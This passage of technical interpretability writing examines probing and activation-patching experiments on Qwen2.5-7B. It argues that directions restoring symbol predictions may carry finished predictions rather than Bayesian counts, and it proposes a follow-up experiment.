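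They also checked how the counts read from Qwen2.5-7B changed when another symbol arrived, using lists with three possible symbols. Each new symbol raised the probe's reading of its own count by between 0.99 and 1.02 and changed the other readings by at most 0.02. Bayesian updating requires these changes, but they add little to the probe results, because any probe that reads the correct count after every symbol must show them. The network might still recount the list each time instead of updating a stored count.

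Chlon and colleagues agree that probes show only that information is available. To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses it, they made pairs of prompts with different counts, called clean and corrupt. They copied activations from the clean run into the corrupt run and measured the log odds $\ell$ between the candidate next symbols:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

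If the log odds are 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupt run and 1.6 after patching, the restoration is 2.6/3, or 0.87. Each patch copied either the whole activation vector or only its component in four directions, learned from the differences between other clean and corrupt runs. The controls used random directions, with the change scaled to the same size.

| What they copied | Layer 24 | Layer 26 |
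|---|---|---|
| whole vector | 0.887 | 0.928 |
| four learned directions | 0.880 | 0.854 |
| four random directions | −0.047 | −0.051 |
| random vector | −0.014 | −0.027 |

The four learned directions restored almost as much as the whole vector, and the random ones restored nothing. This is strong evidence that the learned directions affect the prediction. On a second task, which required matching keys to values, the learned directions restored only 0.25 and 0.34, about half as much as the whole vector.

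Chlon and colleagues describe this as causal use of the decoded statistic, but they fitted the four directions to the differences between runs, not to the probe that reads counts. Runs with different counts usually also differ in their finished predictions. By layer 24 of 28, Qwen2.5-7B may already have computed the next symbol's probability, and copying that probability would restore the output just as well as copying the counts. The experiments therefore don't establish that the directions controlling the prediction encode the counts that the probe reads.

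The results for Pythia and Qwen don't conflict, because the experiments tested different things. Removing the direction with the most variance from Pythia's value vectors showed that this direction wasn't necessary, while replacing the directions that differed between two runs of Qwen was enough to change the output. The experiments also used different models, tasks and layers.

A further patching experiment could test whether the learned directions carry counts or only a finished prediction. The Bayesian predictor that Chlon and colleagues use gives a probability of 0.5 that the next symbol is a one, both after two ones and two zeros and after 50 of each. If the next symbol is a one, the probability for the symbol after it rises to 0.58 in the short context but only to 0.505 in the long one. The experiment would copy the values along the learned directions from the short context into the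 long one and then add a one. If those directions carry the counts and later steps use them, the prediction should move towards 0.58. If they carry only the finished prediction, it should stay near 0.505, but it would also stay there if the network recounted the whole list.
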